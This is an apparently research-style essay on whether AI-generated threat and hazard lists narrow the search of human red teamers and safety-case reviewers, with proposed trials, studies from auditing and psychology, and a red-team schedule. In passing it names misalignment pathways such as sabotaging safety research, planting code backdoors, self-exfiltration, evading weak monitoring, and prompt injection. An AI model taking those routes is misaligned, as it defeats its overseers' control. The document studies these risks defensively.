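Nobody appears to have published a direct trial of AI-written threat lists. Such a trial could have teams of three testers examine the same system, with the same instructions and number of hours. Some teams would get no list. In other teams, all three testers would read the same AI-written list. In the rest, each tester would read a different third of that list, so the team would cover every idea but no two members would see the same one.

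The experimenters could plant 24 failures in the system and prepare two versions of the list, each naming a different 12. In each group with lists, half of the teams would get one version and half the other. Every planted failure would then be listed for some teams and not for others, so the results wouldn't depend on the unlisted failures being harder to find. The experimenters could score teams without a list against both versions and average the results. Ideally, they would also repeat the trial with lists from several models, because a trial with one list might measure only the peculiarities of that list, just as Feffer and colleagues' result may reflect those of five sets of instructions.

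Experimenters can plant only failures that someone has already thought of, but the failures that matter most in practice may be ones that neither they nor the AI thought of. The trial should therefore also count failures that nobody planted, once judges have reproduced them. Judges shouldn't know which group a report came from, because they might look harder for duplicates among teams that shared a list.

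The main outcome should be the number of distinct failures each team finds that the AI-generated list doesn't cover. A developer would also need the total for all failures found, weighted by severity, to decide whether the list was worth using. Researchers could use logs of attempts to check whether testers stayed close to the list, stopped early or overlooked failures they had already triggered.

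Comparing the three groups would help explain any drop in the number of off-list failures found. If only teams with a shared list found fewer than teams with no list, the likely cause would be that teammates had read the same entries. If teams with separate lists found just as few, reading attack ideas would itself seem to narrow people's search. If neither group found fewer, reading attack ideas would not seem to narrow the search, at least with these testers and lists. Testers with separate lists would read only a third as many entries, which complicates the comparison. A fourth group, in which all three testers read the same third, would show whether the amount of reading mattered.

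Teams without a list wouldn't necessarily search widely. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, points out that people left to explore freely may gravitate towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if the exercise rewards finding harms that are easy to identify. The trial should therefore reward every team for distinct failures rather than for the number of reports. The instructions given to every team shouldn't include example attacks, since these would serve as a short list for the teams meant to have none. The experimenters would also have to record or forbid any use of outside chatbots.

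They should analyse the results by team, not by tester or report. They would have assigned whole teams to a list, and pooled coverage has only one value per team. Teammates' results also resemble one another because they talk, divide the work and may share a list. Treating each tester as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is. For teams of m people, the usual correction divides the number of testers by

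1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in testers' results that comes from differences between teams. If ρ is 0.3, 90 testers in teams of three provide only as much information as about 56 independent testers.

The trial would be expensive because it would need many teams. Suppose teams without a list find an average of ten off-list failures, with a standard deviation of three between teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of four failures at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about nine teams in each group. Detecting a loss of two would take about 36 teams per group, or 324 testers in teams of three across the three main groups. The experimenters could use fewer teams if they first had every team test another system without a list, then adjusted for how well each team did. If teams' results on the two systems had a correlation of 0.7, the trial would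 need about half as many teams.

A large developer that runs hundreds of exercises a year, as Google does, could also spread the trial across them by randomly choosing which ones start with an AI-written list. This would take little extra effort, but the results would be noisier because different exercises test different systems.

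## Safety-case reviewers and AI-written hazard lists

A red teamer who distrusts a threat list can ignore it and attack the system, but a safety-case reviewer has to assess the hazard list because it is part of the argument under review. By the time the reviewer sees it, the developer has chosen the hazards, tested safeguards against them and written the conclusion. The reviewer must then judge whether the list is complete after reading a long document written on the assumption that it is.

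### Checking every item on an incomplete list

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to manage its appointments by text message. The developer's safety case makes this argument:

1. The assistant has four hazards. It could show records to the wrong person, give medical advice, double-book a doctor, or obey instructions that a stranger hides in a message.
2. Tests show that a safeguard contains each of the four.
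3. Therefore all hazards are mitigated.

A reviewer could repeat every test, get the same results and still approve a dangerous system, because all the evidence in the case supports step 2 and the mistake is in step 1. For example, the assistant might cancel the appointment of anyone who doesn't confirm within a day, including a patient too ill to look at a phone.

For small risks, the chance of serious harm in a year is roughly

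total risk = risk from listed hazards + (chance that the list omits a serious hazard × risk from that hazard)

Suppose the tests put the combined risk from the four listed hazards at 4 in 100,000, and the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the list omits a hazard with a risk of 1 in 1,000. That possibility adds 5 in 100,000, so more than half of the total risk comes from an unlisted hazard. Even perfect safeguards against the four listed hazards would not reduce that part. The 5% is also the hardest figure to estimate, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that people who have just read a list will underestimate it.

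### Anthropic's eight pathways and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of July 2026, has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic describes eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, hidden backdoors in code, and a model copying itself to outside computers. It divides the expected harm into harm through these pathways, harm through any others, and harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose. It explicitly claims that the list is complete enough, since one of its eight main claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which means that pathways outside the list add little risk.

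Anthropic presents the pathways as its own threat modelling, so the case illustrates the problem of completeness but is not evidence about AI-written lists. Making completeness a separate claim, rather than only assuming it as the hospital's developer did, lets a reviewer challenge it directly.

The support for the claim is thin, however. Anthropic essentially argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and came up with these possibilities. The argument takes about two pages, compared with about 12 for the claim that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It is hard to see what a longer version could have added, because a developer can only test how a model behaves on pathways that someone has thought of.

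Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions before publication.

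The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk to be low, but they based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

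Jurkovic and colleagues therefore didn't simply accept the argument, even though they agreed with its conclusion. Their own reason also depends less on the list being complete, because if a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by any route, it matters less whether there are eight routes or twelve. That reason will weaken as models improve. The reviewers also study these risks professionally and would already have known many of the pathways, whereas a less specialised reviewer would depend more on the list.

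METR's other 2026 reviews illustrate what outside reviewers examine and how much their access can vary. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous, and judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Another METR review (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that models automating research and development posed a very low risk of catastrophe. The original version of that review concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim.

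Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This kind of access could also help reviewers notice a missing hazard. For example, they would probably find a setting like the one that turned off Anthropic's filters for contractors more easily in configuration records than in an argument about how well the filters work.

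Reviewers of AI safety cases have much less to compare a hazard list with than reviewers in older industries, who can draw on decades of accident records. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Reviewers therefore have no standard practice that would make a missing hazard stand out.

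### What auditors do with a colleague's answer

Controlled studies of professional reviewers come mostly from accounting. Some American audit firms must have a second partner, called the concurring partner, review each audit. The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects this partner to be independent and almost adversarial. But Johnstone, Biggs and Bedard (1996), in *Framing Effects and Output Interference in a Concurring Partner Review Context*, point out that the second partner usually learns the first partner's decision before thinking about the issue. This happens even in a "cold" review, which relies on the paperwork alone, because the paperwork describes a decision already made. Similarly, a safety-case reviewer who is financially and managerially independent of the developer can still be influenced by its ideas.

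Johnstone and colleagues gave four partners from a large firm, with 13 to 30 years' experience, a case about how much revenue a company should report from a government contract. Two of them saw a solution suggested by the partner in charge. The researchers also told some of the partners that the client's management usually accepted the firm's advice, and told the others that it usually resisted. All four knew which method the client had used.

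| | Saw colleague's solution? | Client's attitude to advice | Solutions credited | Solutions without the client's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | Yes | Accepting | 1 | 1 |
| Partner 2 | No | Accepting | 2 | 1 |
| Partner 3 | Yes | Resistant | 2 | 1 |
| Partner 4 | No | Resistant | 3 | 2 |

The partners who saw their colleague's solution produced three solutions between them, and the other two produced five. Johnstone and colleagues consider this consistent with interference, in which the first idea a person considers inhibits later ones. However, three partners got credit for working through the method the client had already proposed. Without that credit the totals are two and three, so the groups differ by one idea from one person.

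The scoring of Partner 1 is also debatable. The researchers credited this partner with one solution, but their summary of the partner's think-aloud comments lists three alternative methods. The case had asked for calculations, which may be why the others didn't count. Johnstone and colleagues say they didn't intend such a small study as a test of the theory. The study helps describe where interference could enter a review, but it provides almost no evidence that interference occurs there.

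The client's attitude may also have mattered. The two partners who had read that the client resisted advice rejected its accounting method, and the other two didn't. When the four examined the company's accounts earlier in the session, 36–39% of the first pair's comments concerned future events or consequences for the audit, compared with 13–16% of the other pair's. A reviewer with some reason to distrust a developer might therefore look further beyond its list, though a sample of four is too small to establish this either.

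A 1991 experiment by Frederick, which Johnstone and colleagues summarise, gives better evidence of interference. People studied a list of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. Those who later saw part of the list recalled fewer of the remaining controls. This is part-list cueing, and internal controls are quite similar to the safeguards in a safety case. But the participants were recalling a list they had already studied, whereas a safety-case reviewer may never have seen the missing hazard written down.

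Asare and Wright (2003), in *A Note on the Interdependence between Hypothesis Generation and Information Search in Conducting Analytical Procedures*, studied auditors who already had a set of possible causes for a change in a company's accounts. When the evidence pointed to a cause outside the set, the auditors failed to add new ones. In a safety case, this is more worrying than forgetting a hazard, because a reviewer could read an odd test result that none of the listed hazards explains and not ask what does.

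Johnstone and colleagues note that concentrating on a colleague's answer saves time and does no harm if the answer is right. If it is wrong, the review is just as quick and seems just as efficient. Auditors and safety-case reviewers seldom find out quickly whether the answer was right. A safety-case reviewer may learn about a missing hazard only when it causes an accident.

### Decision aids, review notes and fraud checklists

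Despite these results, one experiment suggests that some help can benefit reviewers. Ballou (1996), in *The Use of Audit Working Paper Review in Reducing the Risk*, studied auditors with specialist knowledge of financial services as they reviewed a colleague's work. An account had changed unexpectedly, and the client had given an innocent explanation. The reviewer might accept that explanation when the real cause was an error or fraud.

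Some reviewers received a decision aid meant to help them recall relevant knowledge. Some had to write review notes, which tell the colleague what to correct or investigate. The aid made reviewers less likely to accept a wrong explanation, while the instruction to write notes made them more likely to accept one. The two effects cancelled out among reviewers who received the aid and had to write notes.

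Ballou suggests that limited attention could explain this. A reviewer must check that the work is legible, accurate and consistent with the rest of the audit while judging how far to trust the client and the colleague. Writing notes may have added to this load, and the aid may have reduced it. Both effects were stronger among reviewers who seemed more likely to make the mistake. Those reviewers were more concerned about the cost of extra work and about matters such as documentation.

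Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. If Ballou's explanation is right, a reviewer who has to comment on every part of such a document may have little attention left for what it omits. A good aid might free up some attention. But Ballou's aid helped reviewers retrieve what they already knew, whereas an AI-written hazard list gives them ideas that aren't their own.

The outcome Ballou measured is also easier to achieve than finding the right cause, because an auditor can reject an innocent explanation without knowing what really happened. Similarly, if the argument for completeness is weak, a safety-case reviewer can refuse to accept that all hazards are mitigated without being able to name a missing one.

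Reviewers may also be better placed to do this than the people who wrote the case. Ballou describes research showing that auditors who prepare the work mainly look for evidence that confirms their conclusion, and seldom consider alternatives unless told to. In a 1993 study by Libby and Trotman, reviewers remembered more of the evidence that contradicted a colleague's conclusion than of the evidence that supported it. This is encouraging, but those reviewers had the contradictory evidence in the file, while the hospital's file contains nothing about patients who don't reply.

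Fraud checklists are closer to AI-written hazard lists, since they supply the items to consider. In *The Efficacy of a Red Flags Questionnaire for Assessing the Possibility of Fraud* (1989), Pincus had auditors judge how likely a company's accounts were to contain fraud. Auditors with a questionnaire about warning signs considered a wider set of signs than those without one, and the set varied less from one auditor to another. Yet the auditors without the questionnaire judged the case better when there was fraud, and the two groups did about equally well when there was none.

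Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*, found something similar with 69 auditors and a case based on a real fraud. Auditors given a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than auditors without one. Auditors given a standard audit programme also planned less effective tests for the fraud than those who had to design their own.

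One possible reason is that a long checklist produces many reassuring answers. A fraudulent company might show three alarming signs but pass 40 other questions, and the auditor may let the 40 outweigh the three. A safety case that lists 60 hazards, 57 of them trivial and well controlled, could similarly reassure a reviewer. The uniformity that Pincus found is also a concern for panels of reviewers. If they all work from one checklist, their agreement that a case is complete may come more from the shared checklist than from the system itself.

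### Hazards and objections written by an AI

A developer may use a model to draft the hazard list in a safety case, in which case the reviewer reads an AI-written list. The reviewer can also ask a model for a separate list to compare with the developer's, or for objections to the safety case's argument.

Such a list may leave out a lot, since the AI systems that Zhou and colleagues compared together matched only 44% of practitioners' risks. Studies of engineered systems are somewhat more favourable to AI. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to help analyse the hazards of an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found its work unreliable without human intervention, but concluded that it could outperform human experts with a carefully designed procedure. Newer models would probably need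 less intervention.

In *CoDefeater*, an early study of two systems, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked models for defeaters instead of hazards. A defeater is an objection that would undermine a claim in a safety case. The models found defeaters that people had already identified as well as plausible new ones. An objection such as "the case assumes every patient reads messages" directs the reviewer to an assumption from which several missing hazards may follow. It could therefore widen a review more than another hazard on a list would, but the study did not measure what reviewers went on to think of after reading the models' output.

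Anthropic's August report already includes AI-written criticism, following its assessment of misalignment risk with about two pages of review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. An outside reviewer who reads the section in order will see Claude's criticisms before writing any. Those criticisms might draw attention to something reviewers usually forget, as the null-check comment did in the code review experiment, but the reviewer might also assume that Claude has found all the serious weaknesses. Claude is also commenting on a case about the safety of Claude models, so a blind spot that makes a model dangerous could keep it from noticing the danger.

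Agreement between AI-written lists can mislead a reviewer in the same way that a shared threat list misleads a capture-recapture estimate. Suppose a developer's model lists 30 hazards, a reviewer's model also lists 30, and 27 appear on both. The formula estimates a total of about 33 hazards, all of which the two lists already cover, but both models may have missed the same hazards. If the developer and the reviewer used the same model, the overlap would be even weaker evidence of completeness.

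No published experiment appears to have measured how AI-written hazards or objections affect a human reviewer's ability to notice what a safety case omits. Researchers could test this by taking a thorough safety case and removing one serious hazard, along with everything that refers to it. Some reviewers would read only the case, and others would also read an AI-written list of objections that didn't mention the missing hazard. The researchers would compare how many reviewers in each group identified the missing hazard.

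They would also have to give some reviewers the full case, because a reviewer who writes "the list may be incomplete" about every safety case would seem to catch every omission. A reviewer's doubts about completeness are informative only if they are stronger when something is missing.

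## Ways of working that may keep the search wide

If a team suspects that an AI-written list is narrowing its search, it can try to change how testers think, or when and how they see the list. Which remedy is likely to work depends on why the search narrowed. A break might help a tester who keeps rewording one listed attack, but it won't help someone who reached the end of the list and stopped looking. Most experiments on these remedies used design problems, puzzles and writing tasks rather than red teaming.

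### Warnings and instructions to avoid a flaw

Psychologists call a remedy for fixation a defixation technique, and the easiest to use is a warning. *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation* (Neroni and Crilly, 2020) describes mixed results from warnings. In Luchins's water-jar experiments, the instruction "don't be blind" made people about 55% less likely to get stuck on the old method. Other warnings failed, including one that Smith and colleagues gave to students, who still copied the example creatures.

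In *Following the wrong footsteps*, Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) countered fixation with a more specific instruction. They gave 89 people the bicycle-rack and coffee-cup problems from Jansson and Smith's experiments. Some participants saw no example, some saw a flawed example with a description of its flaws, and the rest saw the same material with an instruction not to repeat the flaws. People who read about the flaws but got no instruction still fixated on the example. The instruction eliminated this fixation, according to an earlier account of the experiment, *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving* (2003). A second experiment with 60 people also suggested that the instruction helps.

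So knowing what was wrong with the example was not enough, which fits how the academics who saw the peanut press behaved. But Jansson and Smith had also told people to avoid an example's bad features, and it didn't work. It isn't clear why the results differ. Chrysikou and Weisberg's participants weren't design specialists, so the instruction may work better on people without engineering habits.

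This kind of instruction is also hard to apply to a threat list, because it has to name what people should avoid. A team leader can say that an entry about images won't work on a text-only system, but can't name the failures the list left out.

Neroni and Crilly suspected that people ignore warnings because they think the warnings are meant for others. In an online experiment, they let some participants get stuck on a water-jar problem and then showed them the simpler solution they had missed. Others read a lecture about fixation, and a control group did arithmetic. Everyone then solved letter mazes in which one long route kept working, until they reached a maze that also had a shorter route.

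The lecture made no difference. Of the people who had read it, 33 of 35 took the long route, compared with 35 of 38 in the control group and only 26 of 36 among those who had seen their own mistake. That last result is a useful improvement, though nearly three-quarters of that group still fixated. The benefit might be limited to similar puzzles, because someone who has just missed one shortcut may start looking for shortcuts. The researchers excluded 59 of the 168 people they recruited for not completing the activities properly, which could have made the groups less comparable.

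A red team could try the same thing on a practice system. Testers would work from a list that omits a planted failure that is easy to find, and the leader would then show them what they had missed. This might weaken omission neglect as well as fixation, since testers would have seen for themselves that a list can be incomplete.

### Breaks, failed attempts and distant examples

Wang, Okada and Takagi (2023), in *How to effectively overcome fixation*, reviewed 53 experiments and distinguished fixation on outside information, such as an example, from fixation on what a person already knows. Letting outside information fade from memory can weaken its influence, so a break might help testers fixated on attack ideas they were shown more than testers fixated on an attack they already knew. The break may have to be long, because students in Smith and colleagues' study were still copying examples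 after a 23-minute gap.

Wang and colleagues also found that overcoming fixation raises success rates on puzzles with a fixed answer but doesn't necessarily improve results on open-ended problems, where people can do better by searching more thoroughly among the ideas they already have. Red teaming is open-ended, so a team that fixates less won't necessarily find more failures. Their review left out studies that discussed the benefits of fixation, so it may overstate the case for overcoming it.

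Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues list physical prototyping as one remedy, which means building a rough version of an idea to see whether it works. Two experiments in the review by Wang and colleagues suggest why this might help. In one, people who had just learned one use for a tool struggled to think of another, but the difficulty disappeared after they physically tried a solution and failed. In the other, chess players tended to keep looking at the part of the board related to a familiar solution. When that solution was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices gradually looked elsewhere.

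Red teamers have a reason to try something different when an attack from the AI-generated list fails, but not when one succeeds. A team leader could ask them to switch to a different kind of attack after, say, three successes with the same technique, though nobody appears to have tested such a rule.

A developer could give safety-case reviewers similar feedback by letting them use the product for a while. A reviewer who booked an appointment through the hospital's assistant and then ignored its messages would find out that it cancels appointments.

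Designers also use distant analogies and rough examples. Lin, Kittur and colleagues (2025) built Inkspire, a sketching tool that suggests concrete analogies for an abstract theme, such as a tortoise for a "protective" car. It also turns polished AI images into rough sketches, because professional designers had said that finished-looking images were hard to build on. Participants used both Inkspire and a standard tool. They rated Inkspire higher for inspiration and exploration, and produced more sketches with it. The study doesn't show which feature helped, and people's ratings are a poor guide to how widely they searched.

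If the result also holds for red teaming, an entry like "get the system to trust the wrong person" might narrow a search less than a polished attack would. It would also be quicker to read.

### Categories instead of examples

Giving testers categories instead of worked examples leaves them less to copy and may also avoid part-list cueing. But categories can still narrow a search, as they may have done for the auditors who received 13 topics.

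Feffer and colleagues used an AI attacker to test how broad a harm category should be. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad harm, such as physical harm. The rate was 16.1% when they named a narrower type, such as loss of life, and 17.3% when they also named one specific danger.

The pattern varied by type of harm. For harms to people's autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% as the wording became more specific, which the researchers attribute to a narrower search. For physical harms, naming a specific danger made well-guarded models more likely to refuse, which is unrelated to the breadth of the attacker's search. The most specific wording worked best only for psychological harm. Because the researchers measured success rates rather than coverage, these results only weakly support using broad categories.

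Defining the harms may not help either. Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions included definitions and 18.7% when they didn't. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one for worked examples.

The main drawback of using categories is that novices may not know how to turn "social engineering" into an attack. They could study worked examples on a different system before the exercise, though some of those examples would probably still influence them.

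### Searching before seeing the list

If testers search on their own before seeing the AI-generated ideas, those ideas can't cause fixation, part-list cueing or omission neglect during that first part of the search.

In an experiment reported in *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people thought of arguments to support a health claim. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas of their own before using it. Those who started alone finished with 5.6 ideas on average, compared with 3.9 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Their ideas were less similar to the model's, and that difference was significant. They took about 12 minutes, compared with ten for the others.

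The lower similarity is partly automatic, because people can't copy the model's suggestions before seeing them. The score also grows with the number of suggestions a person receives, so people who used the model for longer could score higher without copying more. The variety of each person's ideas didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers didn't measure how much different people's ideas overlapped. The experiment therefore shows that starting alone preserves some independent ideas, but not that it widens the search.

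*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes a larger experiment on a task that resembles reviewing a safety case. The 393 participants read documents, some of them untrustworthy, about a town's pollution and wrote an essay recommending what to do. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot with access to the documents for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essay score depended mainly on the number of valid arguments.

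| When people could use the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, those who got it late did better. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but no difference between any two groups at 30 minutes was, so the evidence that starting alone helps when there is more time is weaker than the evidence that it hurts when time is short. People who got the chatbot late also didn't score higher on average than people who never had it.

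Late access may still have had a benefit. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot late made about as many arguments as those who never had it (5.3 and 5.1), but their arguments were significantly less one-sided. Perhaps they had already formed a view and used the chatbot to find what they had missed. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less about the documents than those who worked alone, which would make it harder for a reviewer to notice what a safety case omits.

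These results favour giving testers the list at the start of a one-hour exercise, but having them search unaided first when they have a full day. They don't show how long an exercise must be before the unaided search should come first, because half an hour was plenty for this task but might be very little for testing a complicated product. The graders also gave credit only for arguments on a fixed list of valid ones, so the experiment couldn't measure the equivalent of off-list findings.

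Some practitioners suggest the same order. A developer interviewed by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues suggested getting a summary of the code, looking for issues, and then asking the assistant whether there were any more. Tufano and colleagues also advise adding an automated review last. But if testers know the list is coming, they may search less carefully beforehand, as people seem to do when they expect computer prompts on mammograms. Giving testers credit for failures they find before the list arrives might prevent this.

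A safety-case reviewer could read a plain description of the system and list its hazards before opening the developer's case. This would take longer and duplicate some of the developer's work. But the duplicated hazards would be quick to compare, and any hazard that only the reviewer listed would be an obvious one to ask about first.

### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

A stricter version of the unaided start makes people record their conclusions before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance of advice. It is mainly a remedy for automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes evidence that such steps reduce this bias more reliably than explaining the AI's advice does, at least when people make one decision at a time. But it also describes a study in which three forcing steps failed when 373 people judged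 how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent.

People who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's can still change it. In an experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final answer. On average, their final answers were about halfway between their first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had more influence when the experts were under time pressure.

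When testers report their findings before seeing the AI's list, those findings stay in the record whatever the list contains, but the list may still narrow the rest of their search. An estimate is more vulnerable because it can be revised after seeing the AI's answer. Safety-case reviewers are therefore more exposed than testers, since a reviewer who has judged the evidence inadequate could read a confident AI assessment and soften the verdict. Keeping both the original and revised verdicts would at least let someone else see the change.

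Forcing steps can also be unpopular. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), users gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best. Too much interruption can also add to people's mental load and make them perform worse, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Asking testers to submit their findings once, before they see the list, should annoy them much less than asking them to justify every attack.

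### Different lists for different testers

Giving each tester a different part of the list should reduce overlap within the team, although individuals could still fixate on the entries they were given.

In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) tested a similar approach with short stories. They thought Doshi and Hauser's AI-assisted stories had become more alike because all the AI's plot ideas came from the same prompt, so they had GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten different personas. Participants could request one plot or up to five, chosen at random from the 300, while a control group wrote without help.

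The 97 resulting stories were about equally similar to one another in all three groups. On a 100-point scale, a story's average similarity to the centre of its group was 90.6 without AI plots, 90.1 with one and 90.2 with up to five. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI plots had raised this figure by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

The study suggests that AI ideas needn't make a group's work more alike if people see sufficiently different ones. But it was small, and no participants received plots from a single prompt, so the harmful effect it seems to have avoided was observed in a different experiment. One analysis found that people offered a single plot wrote significantly more varied stories than the control group, but a more cautious analysis, which counted each story only once, did not find this.

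Dividing a list of attack ideas among testers may do little unless the ideas are varied. Shuffling the list first gives every tester a mixture, but several may read about the same themes. Giving each tester one category reduces this overlap, but testers may feel obliged to stay within their category. In a study by Regnell and colleagues, inspectors assigned to different perspectives still found much the same defects.

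*STAR* describes a larger attempt to vary what red teamers try. A program gave 225 red teamers assignments that randomly combined elements such as the rule the model should break, how aggressively to push it and the kind of use to imitate. They chose their own topics within these limits. The researchers concluded from a map of the conversations that these covered the target area well and clustered less than those from two earlier exercises.

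Their counts are less favourable. They sorted the conversations from all the exercises into 20 themes, and the three most common themes made up 56% of STAR's conversations, compared with 52% and 43% for the earlier exercises. Some of this concentration was deliberate, because the STAR researchers paid particular attention to hate speech and stereotypes. But advice and recommendations, the most common theme in conversations flagged by real users, made up 30% of those conversations and only about 1% of STAR's. Many of those users may have been reporting unhelpful answers rather than dangerous ones. Even so, giving testers separate assignments can spread them across the area a developer has chosen without helping them notice problems outside it.

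### Rewarding off-list findings and asking the AI for gaps

Reserving time for attacks that aren't on the list is meant to keep testers from stopping once they finish it. Giving testers credit for off-list findings gives them a reason to use that time well. STAR mentions earlier work on rewarding people for finding important weaknesses, but says nobody had applied it to human red teaming of generative AI. There seems to be no good test of either idea on threat lists.

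Adding blank rows to the list for testers' own ideas may not be enough. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) gave reviewers a form with three empty fields to encourage them to suggest several solutions to a problem. The reviewers suggested only one, and some felt overwhelmed, though only three people took part. Offering testers credit for finding failures may lead them to submit trivial variations, so a developer should give credit only for confirmed failures that need a separate fix.

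After the testers have searched, an AI could compare what they tried with the parts of the system and list what they missed. The less one-sided essays in the experiment by Zhi and colleagues give this some indirect support. The model should probably work from a description of the system, including its settings, logs and outside users, because working from its own list of attacks may produce only more attacks of the same kind. With the description, it might flag the accounts of outside contractors as possibly unchecked, even if its own list included no failure there. It will still miss any part of the system that the description omits.

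### A day for a team of six

If the list is delayed, six people searching alone will find some of the same failures, and newcomers may spend much of the morning not knowing what to try. Several developers in the study by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues thought an AI's review would be most useful to people new to a team. The most serious drawback is that a known attack that takes a minute to check might go untested until the afternoon.

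The schedule below is meant to limit these drawbacks. The day before the test, a model writes a list of 60 attacks. The team leader, who isn't one of the six testers, keeps it. Newcomers practise with full worked examples on another system. On the day of the test, a program runs the listed attacks from the start, and a separate engineer checks any entries that the program can't, such as an internal setting. If either finds something serious, the leader immediately tells the developer, who works on a fix in another copy of the system so that the test doesn't change.

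| Time | What the testers see and do | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:15 | All six read a description of the system and a few broad types of harm, with no example attacks. | Mostly inference, with weak support from simulated attackers |
| 9:15–11:15 | All six search alone, without AI. | Experiments on writing and reasoning |
| 11:15–11:30 | Each submits the failures found so far and three untried ideas. | Experiments on single decisions, with mixed results |
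| 11:30–1:30 | Three testers, drawn by lot, each read a different ten entries. The other three reread the system description for the same length of time. All six then search alone. | One small experiment on stories supports the different entries. The comparison uses ordinary experimental logic. |
| 1:30–2:15 | Lunch, with no discussion of findings. | Experiments on breaks, with mixed results |
| 2:15–3:30 | The three who haven't seen any entries each read a different ten. All six search alone. | The same small experiment on stories |
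| 3:30–4:00 | The team merges its findings and sees the results for the listed attacks. An AI names parts of the system that nobody has tried. | Inference, with indirect support from the essay experiment |
| 4:00–5:00 | Each tester works on a neglected part or an untried idea. Only new off-list failures earn credit. | Inference |

Each tester sees only ten entries, partly because examples seem to help more when people see fewer of them. The leader tells testers that a program is already running the listed attacks, so they can use the entries to think of something different. Without this instruction, testers might find fewer failures outside the list just because they spent their time checking it.

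The log should record every attempt, including failed ones, which show where testers looked. For each attempt, it should list who made it and when, which entries that person had seen, and whether one of those entries prompted it. It should also record any use of an outside chatbot. Without a record of who saw what, a capture-recapture estimate would be hard to trust.

The team can test whether the list narrowed the search only between 11:30 and 1:30, when three testers have seen entries and three have not. It should compare how many distinct off-list failures each group finds in those two hours, leaving out anything the team found earlier. Someone who doesn't know which group found which failures should check each one against all 60 entries, so that "off-list" means the same thing for both groups.

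If the testers who have seen entries find three such failures and the others find six, the difference would suggest narrowing but could easily be due to chance. Assuming the counts vary as independent rare events do, the standard error of the difference is √(3 + 6) = 3 failures, as large as the difference. If the team repeated the comparison in 20 exercises and the average difference stayed the same, the standard error would fall to 3/√20, or about 0.7, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Real testers differ in skill, so the team would probably need more than 20 exercises, though adjusting for the morning's results would reduce the number needed.

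The same comparison could also show that the list widens the search. The program checks the listed attacks anyway, so the main reason to show them to testers is that they might inspire other discoveries. If testers who have read entries consistently find more off-list failures than those who haven't, the leader could share the list earlier in the day. If they consistently find fewer, the leader could give the list only to the program.
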